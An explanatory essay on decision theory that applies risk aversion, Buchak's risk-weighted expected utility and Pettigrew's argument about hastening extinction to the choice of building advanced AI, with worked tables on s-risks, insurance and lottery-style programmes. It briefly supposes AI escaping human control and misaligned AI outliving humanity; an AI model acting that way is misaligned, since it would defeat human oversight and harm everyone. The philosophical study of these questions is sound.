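# Whether aversion to very bad futures counts for or against building advanced AI

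## Very bad futures, risk aversion and the choice about advanced AI

Several large companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches people at most intellectual work, and then "superintelligence" that would far exceed them. Many AI researchers fear that humans could lose control of such systems and even go extinct as a result. The possible outcomes of building them range from great prosperity to the death of everyone, and nobody knows the odds. In decision theory, which studies choices under uncertainty like this one, risk aversion is a willingness to accept a lower average benefit in return for more protection against the worst outcomes.

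At first, risk aversion seems to be a reason not to build advanced AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who weighs faster economic growth from AI against a chance that the AI kills everyone at once. If the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year, expects growth to rise to 30 percent, and has a risk aversion of 1.5 on the model's scale, the highest chance of extinction worth accepting is about 0.0028 percent, or 1 in 36,000. A planner with a risk aversion of 1 or less would accept a much higher chance.

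In that scenario, extinction is the worst outcome the planner has to fear. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise separates the likelihood of a harm from its severity, and focuses on loss of control because the harm could be as severe as extinction. But humanity could also survive into a future so full of misery that an early end would have been better, and a person who gives extra weight to the worst possibilities has to give it to this one too. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a moderately risk-averse person who counts all future lives equally should, on his numbers, prefer hastening extinction to preventing it. He stays neutral on whether to accept this conclusion or treat it as a refutation of the premises. Either way, the risk aversion that seemed to count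 against AI because AI threatens human survival can also count against survival itself.

### Prospects and expected utility

A birdwatcher can visit one reserve and see 10 new species for certain, or another with a 60 percent chance of 20 new species and a 40 percent chance of none. Each reserve is a prospect, an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Utility here is a number for how good an outcome is, though decision theorists often use the word for the strength of a preference. If every new species pleases the birdwatcher as much as the last, each can count as one unit of utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by probability. It is 10 for the first reserve and 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 for the second, so a person who maximises expected utility takes the gamble. Many people would take the sure ten, and Cardiff University's *Choosing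 a future for humanity*, which gives this example, treats that choice as reasonable.

The same arithmetic applies to whole futures. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) give a planetary utopia a utility of 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. If civilisation has a 70 percent chance of utopia and a 30 percent chance of dystopia, its expected utility is 70 − 30 = 40, which is better than extinction. Under Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability, a moderately risk-averse chooser values the same gamble at −2 and so prefers extinction.

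### Four kinds of future

Pettigrew sorts what could happen to humanity into four outcomes.

The best outcome is a very good long future, in which humanity lasts a billion years with about 10 billion people alive at any time, nearly all of them living with extraordinary pleasure and fulfilment. The second is a broad middling category that includes long futures with a mix of happy and miserable lives, as well as shorter, happier ones. The third is extinction within a century. In the last, humanity survives a billion years with the same population, but most people live in unremitting pain, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them.

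His unit of utility is one year of human life at the level of the best future. Ten billion people living that well for a billion years come to 10^19 units. He gives the miserable future −10^19, assuming that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. The middling future gets 10^11 and extinction 10^4. These values are stipulated, and one is strange because it counts a century of mediocre life for ten billion people as only ten thousand units, which makes a mediocre year worth about a hundred-millionth of an excellent one.

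A future worse than extinction is a long future whose total value is below that of humanity ending now. Churchill, whom Kowalczyk and Venkatesh quote, imagined one so bleak that a collision with a star "might be a merciful deliverance". The sufferers need not be human. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, counts every being whose interests matter morally, including farmed and wild animals and possibly digital minds. Software is easy to copy, so digital minds could enormously increase or decrease the value of the future. The suffering could also occur without anyone intending it. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of large projects, suffering that powerful agents inflict on purpose, and suffering that natural processes produce with no agent involved.

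Totalitarian lock-in, an oppressive order that lasts long enough to shape most of the future, isn't necessarily worse than extinction. If its subjects lead drab, unfree lives that are still slightly worth living, a theory that simply adds up welfare ranks it above extinction, however much potential it wastes. Other theories can rank it below extinction. Critical-level utilitarianism, for example, holds that a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. Suppose ten billion people each have a lifetime welfare of 1, and extinction counts as zero. Simple addition gives the tyranny a value of +10 billion, while a threshold of 2 gives it −10 billion.

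A future worse than extinction is different from an existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Mogensen quotes, covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential. A humanity that never leaves a modest, contented existence on Earth might fit the second half of the definition, but hardly anyone would call that worse than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) objects that the definition lumps vast suffering together with mere lost potential, and proposes the separate term "suffering risk" for events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. One of its examples is a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. That is a suffering risk but not an existential catastrophe, and it is worse than extinction only if one unhappy being outweighs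 more than ten billion happy ones.

### Where extinction ranks

Setting the utility of extinction at 0 is a convention. Pettigrew sets non-existence at 0 and extinction at 10^4. Subtracting 10^4 from all four of his utilities would lower the expected utility of every prospect by the same amount, so it would change no choice. The order of the outcomes, however, is not a convention. Whether anything lies below extinction, and how much, depends on whose lives count.

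On a view that counts only people alive now, extinction ranks near the bottom because it means an early death for them. Only something like torture or enslavement within their own lifetimes could be worse. A total view adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. On that view, extinction matters mainly because it prevents future lives, so it ranks below good futures and above miserable ones.

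The two views can disagree completely. Suppose humanity either dies out next year or survives, and that if it survives, the 8 billion people now alive will live 40 more years on average. At a generous one of Pettigrew's units per year, those years total 3.2 × 10^11 units. Suppose also that if humanity survives, today's generations live out ordinary lives, and the future turns into either Pettigrew's best outcome or his worst only centuries later.

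| What happens | Counting people alive now | Counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction next year | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary lives now, lasting misery later | +3.2 × 10^11 | about −10^19 |
| Ordinary lives now, lasting happiness later | +3.2 × 10^11 | about +10^19 |

Someone who counts only present people ranks extinction last and is indifferent between the other two futures. Someone who counts everyone ranks the miserable future last, by a margin about thirty million times everything present people stand to lose. They would still rank the futures differently even if they agreed about the probabilities.

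Counting only present people doesn't settle the question against building AI, though. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes roughly this view and compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Everyone alive will die anyway, so an AI catastrophe would deprive them of the rest of a finite life, while success might lengthen and improve it. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He also warns that the analysis leaves out other important factors that bear on which timeline is best overall, and the fate of later generations is surely one of them.

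Giving extinction a single number is a simplification. Mogensen points out that animals would go on living, well or badly, after humans had gone. And if misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) caused the extinction, that AI might survive with advanced technology and have a long future of its own, which could go better or worse. So someone who wants a safe outcome can't assume that extinction by AI would be one.

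### Preventing extinction, building AI, and choosing what to guard against

People debating AI and extinction often conflate three questions: whether to reduce the chance of human extinction, whether to build advanced AI, and which dangers to work on if someone builds it anyway.

People who agree on the need to prevent extinction can disagree about whether to build advanced AI because they expect it to have different effects. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the default outcome of near-term superintelligence is a loss of control that likely ends in extinction, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should want nobody to build it soon. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records the opposite argument from five speakers: superintelligent AI could identify and neutralise threats that humans can't handle,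 so it is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it.

The opposite combination is stranger but just as coherent. Someone whom Pettigrew had persuaded to welcome a quiet, painless end to humanity would still have reason to oppose advanced AI, because AI might not bring that about. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh observe that AI might disempower humanity without causing its extinction, and that speeding up AI in the hope of extinction would also raise the risk of a long, miserable future.

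Preventing extinction is also different from preventing misery, and can make a miserable future more likely. Suppose extinction has a 50 percent chance, a decent or good future 45 percent and a miserable one 5 percent. If the chance of extinction falls to 40 percent and the other two outcomes become proportionally more likely, the chance of a decent or good future rises to 54 percent and that of a miserable one to 6 percent. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures, some of them horrible. It gives disaster shelters as an example of a doubtful intervention, because they may help humanity survive a catastrophe but leave the survivors with worse values and fiercer arms races than before.

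A project could instead move probability from the miserable future to the decent one. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that this is better than moving the same amount from the miserable future to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. That seems right, and nearly trivial, because both projects reduce the chance of misery equally and the first also raises the chance of a decent future. But the argument can't establish how much probability a given effort would move in each direction, and the practical disagreement is mostly about that.

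### Heavier misery or greater caution

A person might fear miserable futures because they think misery matters more than happiness, or because they think gambles with terrible downsides are bad. The first reason is a claim about value and changes the utilities of the outcomes. The second is a claim about choice under uncertainty and changes how much weight each outcome gets, without changing the utilities.

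The Center on Long-Term Risk expresses the claim about value as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. In the earlier example, a civilisation has a 70 percent chance of utopia and a 30 percent chance of dystopia. Someone who counts misery three times as heavily as happiness values the utopia at 100 and the dystopia at −300. The gamble's expected utility is then 70 − 90 = −20, so this person refuses it without being risk-averse. The risk-averse chooser, who valued the gamble at −2, also refuses it, but considers the utopia exactly as good as the dystopia is bad.

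A choice without uncertainty separates risk aversion from giving misery extra weight. Suppose two people, one risk-averse and one who counts misery triple, are each offered a future certain to contain 70 units of happiness and 30 of misery. The risk-averse person accepts, since nothing is at risk and the balance is +40, while the person who triples misery gets −20 and refuses. The bird example involves uncertainty but no misery. There, the person who triples misery takes the 60 percent chance of 20 species, and the risk-averse person may well settle for the certain ten.

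Negative utilitarianism, an extreme view, counts only suffering. Its critics have long said that it would recommend painlessly killing everyone, and Mogensen notes that few contemporary philosophers take it seriously. A milder and more popular view is the procreation asymmetry, on which adding miserable lives makes the world worse while adding happy lives makes it neither better nor worse. This also seems to favour extinction, since any large future will contain some miserable lives and the happy ones would not offset them.

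Mogensen argues that a believer in the asymmetry can't infer from "some future lives will be bad" that it would be "better that there be none". By the asymmetry, adding two people at welfare 1 to a world with one person at welfare 5 makes it no worse. Changing the newcomers' levels from 1 and 1 to −1 and 5 is plausibly an improvement, since one loses 2 and the other gains 4. The final world, with one miserable and one happy newcomer, is therefore not worse than the world without them. So adding something bad and something neutral need not make things worse overall.

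Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a deliberately unrealistic case in which the two attitudes lead to opposite choices. There are two planets, ours and a neighbour, and any civilisation on either has a 70 percent chance of utopia and a 30 percent chance of dystopia. Humanity judges this gamble not worth taking anywhere. It can end itself now, or wait for a technology that would let it prevent civilisation on the other planet before ending its own. The technology has a 50 percent chance of being feasible. Waiting therefore leaves a 15 percent chance of a dystopia next door, a 35 percent chance of a utopia, and a 50 percent chance that both planets end up empty. Someone who gives misery triple weight scores ending now at −20 and waiting at 35 − 45 = −10, and so chooses to wait. The risk-averse chooser scores ending now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, and so chooses to end now, giving up a chance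 to spare the neighbours a gamble that this chooser thinks nobody should take. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh call the result puzzling, but leave open whether it is a strong reason to abandon Buchak's rule.

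## How risk-weighted expected utility treats the best and worst outcomes

The rule that put a value of −2 on the 70–30 gamble between utopia and dystopia comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Besides utilities and probabilities, it takes into account the chooser's attitude to risk, which can differ among reasonable people (Buchak 2017, *Precis of Risk and Rationality*).

### The formula

In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak explains the rule with the example of a day at the beach. The day is worth 2 if the weather is cold (probability 0.2), 3 if it is warm (0.4) and 6 if it is hot (0.4). Its expected utility is 0.4 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 4.

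We get the same expected utility of 4 by starting with the worst outcome and adding each further gain, weighted by its probability. The beachgoer is certain of at least 2. With probability 0.8 the day is at least warm, which adds 1, and with probability 0.4 it is hot, which adds a further 3. The total is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

Buchak's rule keeps these steps and changes the probabilities in front of them. A risk function r turns the probability of getting at least a given utility into a decision weight. With r(x) = x², the 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the 0.4 becomes 0.16, so the day is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12. For any prospect, with utilities ordered from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

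u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Collecting the terms that belong to each outcome gives an equivalent version, in which every utility has a weight of its own:

weight of an outcome = r(probability of doing at least that well) − r(probability of doing strictly better).

For the beach, the cold day gets a weight of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, the warm day 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 and the hot day 0.16. The cold day's weight is higher than its probability of 0.2, and the hot day's is much lower than its probability of 0.4. Multiplying each utility by its weight and adding the results gives 3.12 again.

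The risk function r must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must not decrease in between. The weights therefore add up to 1, a certain outcome is worth exactly its utility, and the value of a gamble always lies between its worst and best outcomes. If r strictly increases, every possible outcome keeps some positive weight. Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that a chooser with such a function always prefers one prospect to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some level. Under this rule, even very cautious people have no reason to reject a change that improves some of these chances and worsens none.

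Easwaran also shows that rescaling all the utilities, or adding the same number to each, leaves every choice unchanged, so extinction can keep a utility of 0.

A linear risk function, r(x) = x, gives ordinary expected utility. A convex one, which gets steeper as x increases, describes a risk-averse person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the risk function can represent how a person divides concern among their possible future selves. With r(x) = x², the luckiest tenth of those selves get 1% of the total concern, because r(0.1) = 0.01.

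With the same r, the gamble on utopia is worth −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −100 + 98 = −2, the value given earlier. It would be positive if the chance of utopia were just over 70.7 percent.

### Birds and lottery tickets

In one of Pettigrew's examples, a birdwatcher named Sheila can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species again counts as one unit of utility. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but its risk-weighted value is 100 × r(½). If r(x) = x^k, Sheila should take the safe trip whenever k is above about 1.03. Preferring 10 certain species to a 60 percent chance of 20, as the earlier birdwatcher did, requires k above about 1.36. Someone with r(x) = x² is therefore more cautious than either choice requires.

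The exponent k can therefore serve as a measure of caution. For several values of it, this is how many species Sheila would accept for certain in place of a chance of seeing 100:

| k | Instead of an 80% chance of 100 | Instead of a 50% chance of 100 | Instead of a 10% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 72 | 35 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 64 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 51 | 12.5 | 0.1 |

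Pettigrew describes a person with k just above 1.5 as only moderately risk-averse, and the middle columns make that believable. But in the last column, where k = 2, Sheila would rather be sure of two new species than have a one-in-ten chance of a hundred. Some people might choose that way, but most of them would probably not call themselves moderately risk-averse.

The bird example relies on the assumption that the hundredth species is as delightful as the first. A defender of expected utility can reply that real birdwatchers get jaded, so a hundred species are worth less than twice as much as fifty, and that this explains the safe choice. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices that can't be explained this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the amounts, and Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, describes the version with a random draw from 100 numbers.

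| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, since A makes them a millionaire for certain. Most also prefer D to C, because an 11 percent chance and a 10 percent chance feel much the same and D pays five times as much. But on tickets 1 to 11, A differs from B exactly as C differs from D, and on the other 89 tickets the two options in each pair pay the same. Expected utility is a sum over tickets, so those 89 tickets add the same amount to both options in a pair and cancel out. An expected utility maximizer who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. This holds whatever utilities the three prizes have, so the diminishing value of extra money can't explain the common preferences.

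Buchak's rule allows the common pattern because the weight of a ticket depends on what the other tickets pay. Let a million dollars have a utility of 1 and five million a utility of 2, and let r(x) = x². Choosing the riskier lottery means giving up a million on ticket 1 for an extra unit of utility on tickets 2 to 11. Those ten tickets are the best part of the riskier lottery in both choices, so the extra unit gets a weight of 0.1² = 0.01 both times. The weight of ticket 1 is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 in the choice between A and B, where a prize on that ticket makes the person certain to be a millionaire. It is only 0.11² − 0.1² = 0.0021 in the choice between C and D, where the prize raises the chance of winning something from 10 to 11 percent. The loss on ticket 1 is therefore larger than the gain in the first choice and smaller in the second, so the rule ranks A over B and D over C.

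The same one percent chance counts more than nine times as heavily at the bottom of a prospect as near the top. Choices about money also depend on how much a person values each extra dollar. Someone who values every dollar equally would value the step from one million to five at 4 units, and 4 × 0.01 is more than 0.0199, so at k = 2 this person would take B. They would show the common pattern only if k were about 2.25 or more.

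A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists two ways to keep expected utility. One is to call the common preferences irrational. The other is to redescribe the outcomes, so that a person who draws ticket 1 in lottery B ends up with nothing and also regrets having passed up a certain million. Buchak rejects both.

### Small chances at either end

The one percent ticket is a small case of something that matters a great deal when the prospects are futures for humanity. Suppose a good future has a utility of 100 and a probability of 0.80, extinction has a utility of 0 and a probability of 0.19, and a miserable future has a utility of −100 and a probability of 0.01. Expected utility gives 80 − 1 = 79. With r(x) = x², the weights are these:

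| Outcome | Utility | Probability | Chance of doing at least this well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80² = 0.64 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.99² − 0.80² = 0.3401 |
| Miserable future | −100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 |

The value falls to 64 − 1.99 = 62.01. Although the rule is for people who fear the worst, most of the fall comes from reducing the weight of the good future by 0.16. Nearly all of that weight moves to extinction, the middle outcome. The weight of misery doubles, but only from one percent to about two.

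This is general for risk functions of the form x^k. If the worst outcome has a small probability q, its weight is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is close to k × q and never more than that. If the best outcome has a small probability p, its weight is p^k, which means that p shrinks by a factor of p^(k−1). The upper limit on how much a bad chance can grow is k. There is no corresponding limit on how much a good chance can shrink. For k = 2:

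| Probability | Weight if it is the worst outcome | Weight if it is the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.1999% | 0.0001% |

The slope of the curve shows why. Easwaran calls this slope the marginal risk-weighting, and recommends thinking about risk attitudes through it instead of through the curve itself. The theory multiplies each thin slice of probability by the slope of r at that slice's place in the ranking of outcomes. For x² the slope is 2x, where x is the chance of doing at least that well. The slope is 2 at the very bottom, where x is 1, then falls to 1 at the median outcome and 0 at the very top. Outcomes below the median therefore gain weight, up to double, while outcomes above it lose weight, and the very best lose almost all of it. In Buchak's example, someone is choosing between a start-up and a dull, stable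 job, and the start-up has a one percent chance of making them very rich. With r(x) = x² that chance counts as one in ten thousand, so it has almost no effect on the choice.

Risk-weighted expected utility can reject a prospect because it gives less weight to the best outcome, even when the extra weight on the worst outcome looks negligible. Suppose a prospect has a one in a thousand chance of a utility of a million, a one in a hundred thousand chance of minus a million, and otherwise yields 0. Its expected utility is 1,000 − 10 = 990. At k = 2, the good outcome contributes 1 instead of 1,000, and the bad one contributes about −20 instead of −10, so the prospect is worth about −19. Someone who steeply discounts unlikely gains will therefore reject it, because little is left to offset the bad outcome. Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction depends on the same mechanism.

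A chooser who uses risk-weighted expected utility also can't replace the good futures with their average. Expected utility treats an 80 percent chance of a future worth 100 as equal to an 80 percent chance of any mixture of futures with that average. Suppose the 80 percent consists of a 79 percent chance of a pleasant future worth 10 and a one percent chance of a spectacular one worth 7,210, perhaps because humanity spreads to other stars. The average is still 100, and the expected utility of the whole prospect is still 79. But at k = 2 its risk-weighted value drops from about 62 to about 5, because the improvement from 10 to 7,210 has a weight of 0.0001 and so adds only 0.72. Many arguments for the importance of the long-term future put most of the value in a small chance of exceptionally good outcomes. A person with this kind of risk function gives that chance very little weight, and would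 care much more about whether an ordinary, pleasant future is likely.

Some of this comes from the choice of x^k rather than from risk aversion itself. Convexity requires the slope to increase toward the bottom of the ranking, but it doesn't require the slope to stop at k there or to fall to zero at the top. For example, r(x) = 1 − √(1 − x) is also convex. With this function, Sheila would trade an even chance of 100 species for 29 certain ones, compared with 25 under x², so the two attitudes are hard to tell apart at even odds. But a one percent chance of the worst outcome now gets a weight of 10 percent, and a one percent chance of the best keeps about half its weight. The value of the prospect of a good future, extinction and misery falls to about 45, and misery lowers that value by 10 points instead of 2.

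The claim that cautious people should mostly ignore unlikely paradises, and merely double or triple the weight of unlikely hells, depends on using a power function. Someone who especially fears very unlikely horrors may be better described by a different curve. Buchak allows other shapes, including functions that give extra weight to both near-certain and very rare levels of utility. Easwaran lets the weights become infinite at the bottom of the ranking, so that the worst outcome takes priority over all the others. The calculations that follow use the power function, a convenient default with a single adjustable number.

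### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak applies the rule to a donor choosing between three kinds of programme. A steady increase programme, such as handing out mosquito nets, makes things slightly better with near certainty. Existential insurance lowers the chance of something massively bad. Her examples are a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons and a group that presses for precautions against pandemics. An existential lottery ticket raises the chance of something massively good but currently improbable. Her examples are SpaceX's plan to colonise Mars and the transhumanist effort to extend human lives indefinitely.

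To isolate the effect of risk attitudes, she has insurance, the lottery ticket and the steady programme each raise expected utility by exactly 1. The bad event has a utility of −100, the neutral one 0 and the good one 100. Insurance moves one percentage point of probability from the bad event to the neutral one, and the lottery ticket moves one point from the neutral event to the good one. The steady programme adds slightly more than 1 to the utility of the neutral event.

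If the bad and the good event each start with a chance of 5 percent, the three programmes raise the risk-weighted value by these amounts:

| k | Steady increase | Insurance | Lottery ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.47 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.91 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.74 | 0.01 |

For example, insurance raises the chance of avoiding the bad event from 0.95 to 0.96, so at k = 2 its gain is 100 × (0.96² − 0.95²) = 1.91. The lottery ticket raises the chance of the good event from 0.05 to 0.06, so its gain is 100 × (0.06² − 0.05²) = 0.11. Here too, the gain from insurance never exceeds k, while the gain from the ticket can fall almost to zero.

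The order of the three doesn't depend on the power function. Buchak proves that it holds for every strictly convex r using mean-preserving spreads, which move probability outward from the middle of a prospect in both directions while keeping the average the same. Switching from insurance to the steady programme moves one point of probability from 0 down to −100 and slightly improves the other outcomes in the middle. Switching from the steady programme to the lottery ticket moves one point up to 100 and takes that small improvement away from the rest. Both changes are mean-preserving spreads, which everyone with a strictly convex risk function dislikes, so they all prefer insurance to the steady programme and the steady programme to the ticket.

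Buchak finds it surprising that, on this theory, no attitude to risk makes the steady programme the top choice. A risk-averse donor prefers insurance, and a risk-seeking donor prefers the lottery ticket. People often support mosquito nets over pandemic prevention because the nets are a safe bet, and they might call this risk aversion, but on this theory the preference must have another source, such as a dislike of not knowing how much the other programmes change the odds.

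There is an exception at extreme levels of risk aversion. Insurance of this kind reduces the chance of the bad event from 5 to 4 percent but leaves the worst case as bad as before. A programme that added 1 to every outcome would improve the worst case slightly. Buchak summarises the resulting attitude as "If we might die in a nuclear war, at least we'll all be healthier!" With the numbers above, the programme becomes the better choice only when k exceeds roughly 100. At that point, Sheila would prefer seeing 40 species for certain to a 99 percent chance of seeing 100.

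### When extinction prevention is insurance

In her insurance examples, Buchak assumes that the event to be prevented is at the bottom of the ranking of outcomes. She notes that calling these events much worse than the status quo depends on a particular way of adding up the good, among other assumptions. For extinction, a lot depends on whether the event really belongs at the bottom.

If nothing is worse than extinction, preventing it is insurance against the worst outcome. Adding 100 to each utility in Buchak's example gives extinction a utility of 0 with a 5 percent chance, an ordinary future 100 with a 90 percent chance, and a wonderful future 200 with a 5 percent chance. At k = 2, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1.91, nearly twice what it is worth to an expected utility maximiser. A risk-averse person who counts only people alive now will usually see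 preventing extinction this way.

Now put a miserable future below extinction. As before, suppose that when the chance of extinction falls, the other two outcomes become more likely in proportion to their present chances. The effect of removing one point of extinction risk depends heavily on how promising survival was to begin with:

| Good future / extinction / misery | Gain in expected utility | Gain at k = 2 |
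|---|---|---|
| 80% / 19% / 1% | +0.98 | +1.57 |
| 10% / 85% / 5% | +0.33 | −0.49 |

In the hopeful case, risk aversion makes preventing extinction more attractive, even though extinction is no longer the worst outcome. The good future is 80 percent likely, and most of the chance of losing it falls in the lower-ranked part of the distribution, where the slope of r is above 1. In the bleak case, survival has the same two-to-one odds that would satisfy an expected utility maximiser, but the good future is improbable and gets almost no weight. Preventing extinction there mostly adds a small chance of a very good outcome in exchange for a slightly higher risk of a very bad one.

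Hence knowing whether extinction or misery is the worst outcome does not settle what a risk-averse person should do about extinction. The ranking determines which outcome's probability gets the most weight, but whether that weight is decisive also depends on how likely the good future is.

### Which of the three is advanced AI?

Different writers' arguments about advanced AI fit all three of Buchak's programmes. Faster economic growth looks like a steady increase. The hope of ending ageing or settling the galaxy looks like a lottery ticket, and is close to Buchak's own example of indefinite life extension. Some speakers in *Why They Disagree* described a form of insurance, since they expected superintelligence to neutralise threats that people can't handle. But each of Buchak's programmes only improves matters, while an AI project might also raise the chance of the worst outcome. A project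 that makes both the best and worst outcomes more likely needs a separate evaluation.

Suppose k = 2, extinction is the worst outcome, and extinction and the wonderful future each have a 5 percent chance. If AI raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, at the expense of the ordinary future, the loss is 1.89. To make up for it, AI has to raise the chance of the wonderful future by almost 10 points, from 5 to about 14.6 percent. For someone who maximises expected utility, a one-point increase would be enough.

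When misery is ranked as the worst outcome, the increase in the chance of the good future needed to offset an extra percentage point of misery, taken from extinction, depends on the starting odds. With the hopeful odds of 80 percent for the good future, 19 percent for extinction and 1 percent for misery, the increase is only about 1.2 points. With the bleak odds of 10, 85 and 5 percent, it is 7 points. Risk aversion of this kind makes people reluctant to accept extra danger mainly when they think things are unlikely to go well anyway.

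Some supporters of AI argue that humanity's prospects are poor without it, so there is little to lose. For a risk-averse person, poor prospects do make the loss of a good future matter less, but they also make a slightly better chance of one worth very little, so the argument works only if AI improves the odds by a lot. Each further percentage point is worth more than the one before it. Raising the chance of the best outcome from 5 to 6 percent is worth 0.11 on this scale, while raising it from 80 to 81 percent is worth 1.61. The rule therefore doesn't treat building AI as a long shot for someone who expects it to make a wonderful future likely.

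Opponents of building advanced AI often appeal to the danger of extinction. If extinction is the worst outcome, an extra point of it lowers risk-weighted expected utility by 1.89, and risk aversion strongly supports them. If misery is the worst outcome, an extra point of extinction taken from the chance of the good future lowers it by 1.59 on the hopeful odds and only 0.19 on the bleak ones. A risk-averse pessimist who thinks survival would probably go badly therefore has only a weak objection to AI on the ground that it might kill everyone. This pessimist should care most about whether AI makes the miserable future more or less likely. On the bleak odds, cutting the chance of misery by one point raises risk-weighted expected utility by 1.91, even if the whole point goes to extinction. An AI that reliably prevented a lasting tyranny would therefore act as insurance, while one that made tyranny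 possible would add to the risk.

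## The argument that risk-averse people should not prevent extinction

Given the bleak odds of 10, 85 and 5 percent, a risk-averse person would prefer not to reduce the chance of extinction. Richard Pettigrew argues that, on his numbers, a moderately risk-averse person should prefer to hasten extinction even if they think a wonderful long future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one. He offers this as a challenge to longtermism, not as a reason to hasten extinction.

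Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. Longtermists usually defend it by calculating expected utility. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, an early draft of his argument, compares two donations. One pays for mosquito nets and has a 90 percent chance of saving ten children, who would each live another 70 years, for an expected 630 years of life. The other lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years with ten billion people alive at any time, that reduction is worth about 9,000 expected years of life. Pettigrew accepts the longtermist's view of what is valuable and disputes only the rule for choosing under uncertainty.

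### Three ways to spend the money

Pettigrew imagines a donor with a large sum of money and three options. The donor can leave things as they are, give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity, or give to the Happy Future Fund, which works to reduce extinction risks and improve the prospects for happy lives. The possible outcomes are his four futures, with these utilities and present probabilities:

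| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

Pettigrew makes the happy future a hundred times as likely as the miserable one to suit longtermists, who often point out that average well-being has risen enormously over the past thousand years and expect the trend to continue. He assumes that a donation to either charity changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and that the chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion to their present values. When a donation to the Happy Future Fund makes extinction less likely, the probability of the happy future therefore rises by a hundred times as much as that of the miserable one.

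Someone who maximises expected utility would give to the Happy Future Fund. Doing so would add about a billion units of expected utility, equivalent to a billion years of human life at an extraordinary level of well-being. Spending the same money on saving a hundred small children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of more ordinary life, and giving it to the Quiet End Foundation would subtract about a billion units.

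With the risk function r(x) = x^1.5, the order reverses. The Quiet End Foundation comes out best, doing nothing comes second, and the Happy Future Fund comes last. At this level of caution, Sheila the birdwatcher would swap a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species for a guarantee of seeing 35.

### The four premises

The calculation is only the last step of Pettigrew's argument, which has four premises:

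1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory picks out, given some attitudes of the chooser's own and some that morality supplies.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. The chooser should use their own probabilities and their own attitude to risk, if these are reasonable, but the utilities should measure moral value and not personal preference.
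4. Given what we now know, a moderately risk-averse person who chooses in this way does best by giving to the Quiet End Foundation.

The opening premise is based on the idea that utilitarianism ranks outcomes but doesn't settle how to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. That requires a separate theory of choice, and longtermists usually adopt expected utility theory without much argument. Pettigrew also gives a stronger version of the argument, in which the chooser combines the risk attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to those of risk-averse people. If that is right, even risk-seeking people should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

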